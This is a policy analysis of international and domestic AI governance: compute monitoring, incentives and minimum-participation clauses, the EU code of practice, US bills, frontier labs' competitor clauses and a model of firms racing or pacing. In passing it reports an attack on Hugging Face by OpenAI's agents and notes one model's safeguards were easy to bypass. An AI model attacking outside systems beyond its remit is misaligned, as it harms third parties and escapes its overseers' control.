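Monitoring is expensive for a small country, and its government might see little benefit in giving up technology it has barely begun to use. The MIRI team expects the United States and China to bear most of the early costs and to share computers with poorer members. Those two countries would also be the first members of the agreement's governing council. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had chips suited to AI. Many governments therefore depend on open-weight models to run AI on their own terms. Supervised access would replace that independence with a service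 the council could withdraw, as Washington withdrew Anthropic's models from US allies.

Better algorithms would weaken both proposals. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 3.7 × 10^22 in three years. Sixteen hidden H100s could then train it in about 67 days. Belfield acknowledges that large efficiency gains would make his scheme much less useful.

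Scher and colleagues respond by proposing a ban on the research that produces such gains. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, few enough to monitor through interviews, informants and intelligence gathering. Member countries would forbid their citizens to fund, teach or join banned research anywhere in the world. Scher and colleagues admit that these powers could help an authoritarian government, but think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more.

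The ban would not bind researchers who already work in countries outside the agreement. The MIRI team thinks a country with little compute would need many years to overcome the coalition's advantage through better algorithms alone. That may be too optimistic, because one good idea can save a lot of compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate. Google researchers published the design in 2017 in a paper that anyone could read.

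## Rewards for joining and costs of staying out

One way to discourage developers from staying out is to refuse to sell them chips. Governments can also reduce the burden of joining, reserve the benefits for members, or pass a law that binds everyone and give members an easier way to comply. The choice depends largely on whether developers can benefit from a scheme without joining it.

### Ten companies and a voluntary scheme

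Suppose ten AI companies can join a scheme whose members test each other's models and share what they learn. Joining costs a company 3, and each member brings a benefit of 0.5 to every member, including itself. In a scheme with *n* members, each member gains:

0.5*n* − 3

If outsiders get nothing, a company that joins alone loses 2.5. The sixth member breaks even and the seventh gains 0.5, so once six companies have joined, the others want to join. With ten members, each gains 2 and would lose that by leaving, so none leaves. But if nobody has joined, nobody wants to be first. Both outcomes are stable, so the scheme can remain without members even though all the companies would prefer ten.

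Now suppose outsiders get the benefit too, for example because safer models prevent a scandal that would hurt the whole industry. A company that joins adds 0.5 to its own benefit and pays 3, so it loses 2.5 however many others have joined. Nobody joins, although each new member would bring the ten companies a total benefit of 5 at a cost of 3.

A *minimum-participation clause* is a rule that an agreement binds nobody until enough parties have joined. Suppose the scheme needs seven signatures and outsiders get nothing. A company can then sign without risk, because it loses nothing if fewer than seven sign and gains at least 0.5 if seven or more do.

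The clause also helps when outsiders share the benefit. If six companies have signed, the seventh chooses between an agreement that brings it 0.5 and no agreement, so it signs. The eighth would gain 1 by signing but 3.5 by staying out, so it stays out. The table shows what happens at other thresholds.

| Signatures required | Companies that sign | Gain for each member | Gain for each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
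| 7 | 7 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 9 | 9 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | No outsiders |

Requiring all ten signatures leaves nobody outside, but it gives every company a veto. If joining costs one company 6 instead of 3, that company would lose 1 by signing, so it refuses and the other nine get nothing. The nuclear test-ban treaty has this problem because it can't enter into force until all 44 named states ratify it.

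When outsiders share the benefit, joining leaves a company 2.5 worse off than staying out, so a penalty of more than 2.5 on outsiders makes joining the better choice, whatever the other companies do.

### The European Union's code for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can show they obey the law by following the code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than with other methods.

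A company that refuses to sign the code still has to pay for compliance. If following the code costs 3 and proving compliance some other way costs 4, a company saves 1 by signing, even if nobody else signs. The EU therefore doesn't need a minimum number of signatories to get started.

The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models. Its third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the few whose models pose "systemic risk", a legal classification based mainly on training compute.

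In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, which had called the copyright rules an overreach, signed only the chapter on safety and security. It must show by other means that it meets the duties on copyright and transparency. xAI would probably have signed nothing if companies had not been allowed to sign chapters separately.

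Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai aren't on the list. When Meta refused to join in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected to legal uncertainty and to measures that he thought went far beyond the AI Act.

Companies that don't sign the code are in much the same position as those that stay out of the EU's separate code on marking AI content. The Commission suggests that they do a *gap analysis*, comparing their own measures with those in the code they didn't sign. It may also ask them for more information and for access to their models. For companies that do sign, the Commission concentrates on whether they follow the code, and it may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

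### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could do little about violations until 2 August 2026. Since then, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the European market, and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. Even a 1% chance of such a fine is an expected cost of €30 million, which may well exceed the cost of a gap analysis.

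On 24 August the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, sent providers its first formal requests for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office expected providers to have already drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the code or complied with its three chapters another way. Providers whose models pose systemic risk got additional questions. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could bring it evidence about companies that answer badly or not at all.

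A request for information is an early step, and the office has limited means to follow it up. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office also depends on others to report problems. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act, complained that the EU learned of the OpenAI intrusion into Hugging Face from a company's blog post, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet.

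The law's effect on Chinese developers is uncertain. Losing the European market would matter less to a developer that gives its weights away than to one with many paying customers there. DeepSeek has also already rejected European law in its dispute with Italy.

### Licensed verifiers and safe harbours

American reformers have proposed a different reward, legal protection. A government would set safety standards and license private organisations to check whether AI systems meet them. Developers who passed would get a *safe harbour*, which could, for example, limit the damages they owe if their model later causes harm. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits, but it didn't pass.

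Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of having to pay $500 million in damages, an expected cost of $10 million. If a verifier's approval costs $3 million and removes half of this liability, the developer gains an expected $2 million by applying.

But the protection also weakens the developer's reason to be careful. Suppose an extra safeguard costs $4 million and would cut the chance of the accident from 2% to 1%. Without a safe harbour, the safeguard saves the developer $5 million in expected damages, so it is worth buying. If the safe harbour halves the developer's liability, the saving falls to $2.5 million and the developer won't buy it. A safe harbour can therefore make models more dangerous unless the verifier requires at least the precautions developers would otherwise have taken.

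Competition between verifiers could make this worse. If one verifier approves 60% of applicants and another 95%, and both approvals bring the same protection, weak developers will choose the second. TRUSTe's privacy seal, which websites paid for, attracted less trustworthy sites, which suggests the worry is realistic. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* criticises OpenAI for proposing that developers hire their own auditors, and reports that Anthropic's policy framework includes safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators. Fathom is a non-profit that has spent two years promoting licensed verifiers, so it has a stake in this comparison.

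A private market may also be unnecessary. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews a policy blueprint, points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories. Government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry. The paper argues that liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, is what would give a developer's other obligations consequences.

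State governments have moved cautiously. According to Fathom, Virginia ordered a formal study of licensed verifiers in April 2026, and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May. In the pilot, the state will set safety outcomes, independent experts will check products against them, and participating companies can show customers the result. That reward is closer to a seal of approval than to a safe harbour, and it will work only if customers notice it.

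### Public purchasing and insurance

A government can also reward members by buying from them. The best American evidence comes from FedRAMP, a programme that has checked the security of cloud services for federal agencies since 2011. Companies don't have to apply, but agencies are supposed to buy only approved services. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, found that agencies' use of FedRAMP approvals had more than doubled in about two years. But 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed still used some services without approval. A purchasing rule gives companies much less reason to join when agencies ignore it, and no reason if they don't want government customers.

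Fathom lists access to insurance as another incentive. Insurers could charge less for a model that has passed an independent check, or refuse to cover one that hasn't. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies, so a developer or its customers might value any check that restored their cover. Insurance works best for frequent, moderate losses, because insurers can use past claims to set prices. No insurer has such a record for AI catastrophes, and even an insured company can't pay damages beyond its assets and its policy limit.

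### Certifying countries instead of companies

These rewards come from a single government and work mainly on companies that want to do business in its territory. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack summarise their 2023 plan to extend incentives beyond one country. An International AI Organization would certify countries that enforce AI regulations meeting shared standards. To keep its certificate, a country would have to ban imports of goods that contain AI systems from uncertified countries. It might also have to stop exporting AI chips to those countries. The plan does not cover systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes.

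The ban puts more pressure on outsiders as more countries join. Suppose a country exports $10 billion of goods containing AI each year, and meeting the standards would cost it $3 billion. If members buy 20% of those exports, staying out costs $2 billion, so the country stays out. If the members' share rises to 40%, staying out costs $4 billion, so the country joins. Its own market then closes to outsiders too, which raises the cost of staying out for the next country. Trager and his co-authors think a few major players could start the process. Those players would need to be large importers, because ten small countries that together buy 5% of the exports would hardly affect anyone's decision.

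The plan borrows from organisations that oversee aviation and shipping and combat money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere treat transactions with those countries more cautiously. A 2021 International Monetary Fund study estimated that a listing reduced a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of its GDP on average. Many listed countries have passed reforms and come off the list. Iran and North Korea have stayed on the FATF's stricter black list for years, which suggests that economic pressure works best on governments that already depend on foreign trade and finance.

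Certifying countries also means the organisation doesn't have to find every AI developer in the world, because each government supervises the developers in its own country. But this approach depends on those governments being honest and competent. A careless company in a certified country could keep selling until its government caught it. Companies in uncertified countries would lose their export markets even if they were careful.

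### Trade limits in the Montreal Protocol

The most encouraging precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out CFCs and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The protocol combined a minimum-participation clause with limits on trade. It could enter into force only after ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the chemicals. The consumption threshold ensured that the first members included the largest markets.

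The Montreal Protocol entered into force in January 1989. Members had to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-members within a year, and to stop exporting to them from 1993. They later banned imports of certain products that contained the chemicals. A non-member was exempt from these limits if the members agreed, based on its data, that it fully complied with the rules. Similarly, the EU lets AI companies that haven't signed its code of practice show in other ways that they comply with the law.

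By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. The economist Scott Barrett gives the trade limits much of the credit, because they made part of the benefit depend on membership. Outsiders still shared the ozone layer's protection, as in the second version of the ten-company example, but the limits restricted their access to members' markets. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992. Taiwan couldn't join for diplomatic reasons but followed the rules anyway to protect its trade.

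The trade limits probably helped persuade countries to join, but other things changed at the same time. In 1990 members agreed to set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs, and China and India joined over the next two years. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes, which made compliance cheaper. Nobody can tell how many countries would have joined for the money and the substitutes alone.

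An AI import ban would be harder to enforce than a ban on CFCs. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for CFCs, and could at least ask about any AI model inside a car. But the car's engineers may also have used a different model to design it, which would leave no trace in the finished car. Members of the ozone treaty faced the same problem with electronic parts that factories had cleaned with CFCs, and in 1993 they decided that restricting such goods wasn't feasible. Many AI products also cross borders as online services or downloaded files, which customs officers don't see.

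### Would an import ban be legal?

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members from banning each other's goods or favouring some members over others. Exceptions include measures necessary to protect human life or a country's essential security. A government that relies on the exception for human life must not discriminate arbitrarily between countries where the same conditions prevail.

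The closest case concerned a United States ban on shrimp from countries it hadn't certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the ban, although it accepted that protecting turtles was a legitimate aim. It objected that American officials had pressed other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as their own, and had refused shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if the boat came from an uncertified country. The United States then made its rules more flexible and tried to negotiate an agreement with the countries affected, and in 2001 the Appellate Body accepted the revised ban.

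A ban on AI from uncertified countries could face the same objection if it shut out a developer whose own model met every standard. Members could reduce the risk by inviting every country to help write the standards and by letting individual companies prove compliance, as the Montreal Protocol let non-members do. But if companies could prove compliance on their own, their governments would face less pressure to join, and the purpose of the ban is to create that pressure.

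A legal victory might not change much. The Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. Retaliation may be a more serious risk. If China stayed out, members would have to turn away Chinese goods containing AI, and China could respond by restricting exports that members need.

### When a leading state would join

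An import ban puts little pressure on a state that expects to dominate AI. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) use a simple model to ask when such a state would join a treaty. The guarantees in the title come from a secure processor on each AI chip, which could provide hardware attestation and stop the chip from breaking agreed rules.

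The model has two rival states. If both keep to the treaty, each gets a value of 1. Otherwise they race. Let *W* be the value of winning the race, *d* the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, and *p* the chance that a given state wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe both have a value of 0. A state prefers the treaty if:

*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1

Aarne and Petrie first use the model to ask whether a state already in the treaty would secretly break it. They assume winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. The left side is then 1.5 × 0.9 × *p* = 1.35*p*, so a state keeps to the treaty if its chance of winning is below 1/1.35, or 74%. A state that cheats has a better chance of winning the longer it goes undetected, so quick detection makes the treaty more stable.

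The decision to join follows the same formula, except that one state may start well ahead. Aarne and Petrie suggest that, given plausible values, even a state with an 80% chance of winning might join. With the values above, such a state wouldn't join, because 1.35 × 0.8 = 1.08, slightly more than the 1 it would get from the treaty. The table shows how small changes affect its decision.

| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe | Value of racing with an 80% chance of winning | Better choice |
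|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 1.08 | Race |
| 1.5 | 20% | 0.96 | Join |
| 1.3 | 10% | 0.94 | Join |
| 2 | 10% | 1.44 | Race |
| 2 | 40% | 0.96 | Join |

The state that is behind can also make the treaty more attractive to the leader by offering concessions, such as accepting a smaller share of the world's AI chips. In the first row, these concessions would have to raise the treaty's value to the leader from 1 to more than 1.08.

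These results depend on what governments believe, which may be wrong. In the first row, neither state would join if both thought they had an 80% chance of winning, even though at least one would be mistaken. Nobody knows what chance of winning America's estimated four-month lead over China gives it.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the model treats losing to a rival as equal to a catastrophe, although most governments would prefer defeat to extinction. If losing is worth 0.3, racing in the first row is worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 1.13, so the leader needs a larger concession. The model also assumes the treaty collapses after any violation, whereas real governments might argue for months over a refused inspection, as the IAEA's members did over Iran.

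### Three bills in the US Congress

Within a single country, a legislature can make the checks compulsory. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, frontier developers would have to get a form of outside audit, and CAISI would license the "independent verification organizations", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would also have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, labour and civil society groups opposed the draft.

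Eleven AI bills passed House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more serious proposals that were before Congress by early December, none of which has passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

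| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Form in early December | Revised bill | New bill, announced 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
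| Main rule | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or public use |

The SAFE AI Act would cover models that a company never releases, which most voluntary schemes do not. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people, and let the government limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy, who wants companies to show "they've done their homework", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

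AI companies have supported some compulsory checks. OpenAI endorsed required outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are now. A company can gain from a law that binds its competitors, especially if it already does most of what the law requires, so the company's support is weak evidence that the law is strict.

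### The case for and against compulsory checks

Supporters of compulsory checks argue that a voluntary scheme gives the least information about the companies that most need checking. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders in September that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They wanted mandatory, independent audits. A legal duty to undergo audits would also make refusal a violation, so the regulator could act without first guessing why a company refused.

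Supporters can also point out that the American scheme is no longer clearly voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request and released it widely only after officials approved. In August, five Democratic senators complained about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). A law could at least specify which standards apply and give developers a way to appeal.

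Opponents worry about conflicting rules. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, wants a single national rulebook, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). All three bills would let states add their own requirements, so a developer might have to run similar tests for the federal government, California and New York. Large companies can afford this more easily than small ones, although high compute thresholds would exempt most small developers.

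A more basic objection is that the tests may not be good enough to decide who can release a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites the UK AI Security Institute's own warning that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. A compulsory test could block a harmless model or give a dangerous one official approval. The paper also reports that some researchers want developers to provide positive evidence of safety, while another expects policymakers to need convincing proof of danger before they intervene. If tests are unreliable, requiring proof of safety will stop more safe models, and requiring proof of danger will let more dangerous ones through.

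The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a requirement to test every frontier model will work only if CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up with releases. Otherwise, the government has to delay models or allow their release without the required tests.

Compulsory checks would also miss some outsiders. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covered developers in interstate or foreign commerce whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. DeepSeek's R1 took about a twenty-fifth as many. Congress could lower the threshold, but it would still have trouble punishing a foreign company that publishes its weights and has no American staff or assets.

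Fathom proposes making checks compulsory for catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control, and keeping them voluntary for ordinary harms to people and property, where insurance and customers' preferences can have more influence. This split makes sense in principle, because a single developer's refusal matters much more when its model could cause a catastrophe. But the same model can pose both kinds of risk, so a developer would often face both sets of checks.

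Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if it were enacted in January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028. The power to halt a dangerous model in an emergency would begin almost immediately.

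## How outsiders change what participants promise

A developer that makes a voluntary safety promise has to compete with developers that make none. The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all include clauses that allow for this. Some let a company lower its safeguards or decline to pause because a competitor is less careful. A single outsider can therefore weaken the promises of other companies.

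### Customers, staff and a shrinking lead

Suppose five developers agree to test each new model for three months before release. If all five do, customers have to wait no matter which company they prefer. But if one drops out, it can sell its model three months before the others. Some customers will switch to it, and engineers who want to work on the newest models may move there too.

Waiting also uses up a company's lead. A company three months ahead of its nearest competitor loses half its lead if it waits six weeks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a delay of that length "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

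Participants may also relax their safeguards because an outsider seems to make them pointless. Suppose 1,000 people want to use AI for a cyberattack. With an outsider's unprotected model, 20 would succeed. With a participant's stronger model, 50 would succeed if it had no safeguards. If the participant keeps effective safeguards, the attackers use the outsider's model and 20 succeed, so the safeguards still prevent 30 attacks. They would prevent none only if the outsider's model were at least as useful to attackers.

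Participants can also influence outsiders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But a company has to stay near the front to have this influence, which speeds up the race. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the influence doesn't justify speeding up the race, because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards far too low.

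### Three clauses about competitors

The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026 with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind revise their frameworks, so later versions may differ.

| Company | What a competitor does | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Lower its own safeguards against that risk | Confirm the facts, judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, announce the change, and stay more protective than the competitor |
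| Google DeepMind | Does not adopt similar protocols | Not adopt some of its own | None in the clause itself |
| Anthropic | Will soon have a highly capable model but can't show that it is safe | Continue without the delay it would otherwise have promised | Publish its reasoning if it relies on the comparison |

OpenAI's clause has the clearest limit, because the company must remain safer than the competitor it cites. But if that competitor has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could greatly weaken its own and still meet this condition.

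### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic would have to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, whatever its competitors did. Earlier versions of the policy already included an exception, warning that Anthropic might lower its requirements if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

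Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, announced on 24 February (Anthropic, 2026), gave competitors' conduct a much larger role. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic gives two main reasons. The total risk depends on every developer, so one company's safeguards can't keep it low. And if careful companies paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

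Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two cases, both involving a "highly capable" model. Such a model either could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or is part of a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration in AI progress.

- *Anthropic is in the lead.* If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
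- *Every competitor is careful.* If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good overall.

A single competitor can keep both of Anthropic's promises to delay from applying. Suppose Anthropic and three competitors are about to build highly capable models, Anthropic isn't in the lead, and only two of the three competitors can show that their models are safe. Neither promise requires a delay, because Anthropic isn't ahead and not every competitor is careful. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but it doesn't promise to.

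### Should a promise depend on competitors?

Supporters of these clauses argue that a company that pauses alone may only give the lead to a less careful competitor. If a company with a three-month lead pauses for six months, it ends up three months behind, and its competitor decides how to protect the most capable model. A conditional promise also gives competitors some reason to be careful, since their safeguards can oblige the company to match them. And a company may be more likely to keep a limited promise than one that could put it out of business.

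Critics reply that each company can cite the others. Even if every company is careful, none may be able to prove it. Suppose a company has four competitors, and there is an independent 80% chance that each can show strong safeguards. The chance that all four can is:

0.8^4 = 41%

With ten competitors it would be 11%. A promise that depends on every competitor therefore becomes weaker as more companies reach the frontier.

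The company also judges whether the condition holds, although it profits from one of the answers. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outside observers regard the policy's revision as a broken commitment and ask why any other company should make one if Anthropic can't. The damage to trust is hard to measure, but it affects unconditional promises too, because a company that has rewritten one pledge under competitive pressure could rewrite another.

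Anthropic's later conduct weakens the claim that acting alone is impractical. In November 2026 it said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, although no law or agreement required this. But a serious safety problem might require a much longer delay.

### Evidence that a condition has been met

To justify lowering a safeguard, a company would need to show that a competitor's model has the dangerous ability, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that matching them would add little harm. Outside testers can check the first two points for an open-weight model. GLM-5.3's safeguards, for example, proved easy to get past. But the model was less capable than the leading American systems, so its weak safeguards are poor grounds for removing safeguards from a stronger model.

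Evidence about what a competitor will soon build is much harder to get. Chip purchases and employees' accounts can help, but neither shows exactly what an unreleased model can do. An evaluator with access to several companies could compare their internal models and publish only whether the condition held, but it could not do this for an outsider that refused access.

If Anthropic thinks the industry's risk is high and goes ahead partly because competitors pose similar risks, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, must both approve. Outside review is required only if the trust requests it, or if the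 report covers highly capable models and leaves out information that a safety researcher would consider important.

### The debate about slowing down together

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could outpace people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that the signers came from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

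Amodei (2026) took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors (*recursive self-improvement*). The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also alarmed him, and he feared that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He had seen little use for a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them, but he now thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the dangers.

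Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of this would need government support because competitors can't legally coordinate on everything. He wanted democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify it.

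According to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf agreed that competition could make AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to go public. A company in that position could benefit from rules that slowed its competitors, even if its concerns were genuine.

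On 30 November Amodei said that whenever Anthropic finishes a model more capable than any before it, the company will unilaterally wait 14 days before using that model to help improve its successors. He recommended a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). For a company with a three-month lead, 14 days is about 15% of the lead, while 60 to 90 days is two-thirds to nearly all of it.

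In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if people will lose control of AI after six more generations of models, the wait gains 6 × 14 = 84 days. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop whether or not its competitors do. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. They disagree about how dangerous continued development is and how much one company's restraint can achieve.

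### A model of two competing firms

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. In their model, each firm chooses a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and its capability is the total of its past speeds.

The *safety threshold* rises with safety research at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm stays at or below this threshold. If that firm goes above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms can *race*, by developing at full speed, or *pace*, by advancing together at speed *g*.

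A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate *α* and shrink with its competitor's at a lower rate, *β*. It values future profits less than present ones, at discount rate *r*. In the simplest version, the risk of disaster above the threshold is a constant *λ*. For two firms that start level at the threshold, the values of pacing and racing forever are:

pacing = 1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

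racing = 1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*)

Racing makes profits grow faster but adds the risk of losing them all. The table uses *r* = 3, *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples. The units are arbitrary, so only the comparisons matter.

| Risk of disaster *λ* | Both pace | Both race | Stable behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.417 | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
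| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Either pacing or racing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing, but not constant racing |

The boundaries between these outcomes are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) = 0.5 and (1 − *g*)*α* = 1. In the middle row, both firms would be better off pacing but can still end up racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with the same effective risk, a firm with a small lead gets 0.345 if it keeps racing and 0.340 if it slows down until a competitor that always races catches up.

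The threat of future racing can prevent this. Each firm paces as long as the other does, and both race forever if either breaks the arrangement. A firm that cheats then gets 0.345 instead of 0.400. The threat works if pacing is worth at least as much as racing to each firm at every later point. It is believable unless the risk is so high that a firm would rather slow down than race, in which case firms can sustain pacing without the threat.

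Firms also have to notice cheating in time, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a lead before its competitor reacts. With the numbers above, Fudenberg and Koh's formula allows a delay of about 0.61 time units when the risk is 0.9, but only about 0.09 when the risk is 0.6. They suggest that evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay, which supports the first step in Amodei's plan.

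### When a third firm keeps racing

Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, so this extension is not one of their results. Suppose a third firm starts level with the others and always develops at full speed. The frontier then advances at full speed whatever the other two do, so they would lose profits by slowing down without reducing the risk. Their threat to race also no longer deters anyone, because a race is already under way. Both do better by racing, even at a risk of 1.2, where they could hold back if there were no third firm.

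A third firm that starts behind leaves them some time. If it is four months of full-speed development behind and the other two advance at half speed, it catches up after:

4 / (1 − 0.5) = 8 months

If the two participants pause completely, the outsider catches up after four. Until then, their restraint still reduces the risk. But both know roughly when it will stop doing so, which could tempt either to start racing sooner.

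The outlook is better if the third firm is slow. At a speed of 0.4, perhaps because export controls limit its supply of chips, it would never overtake safety research advancing at 0.5. The other two firms could then keep pacing without persuading it to join. This assumes that only the most capable model creates risk, but a careless developer might cause a disaster with a less capable one.

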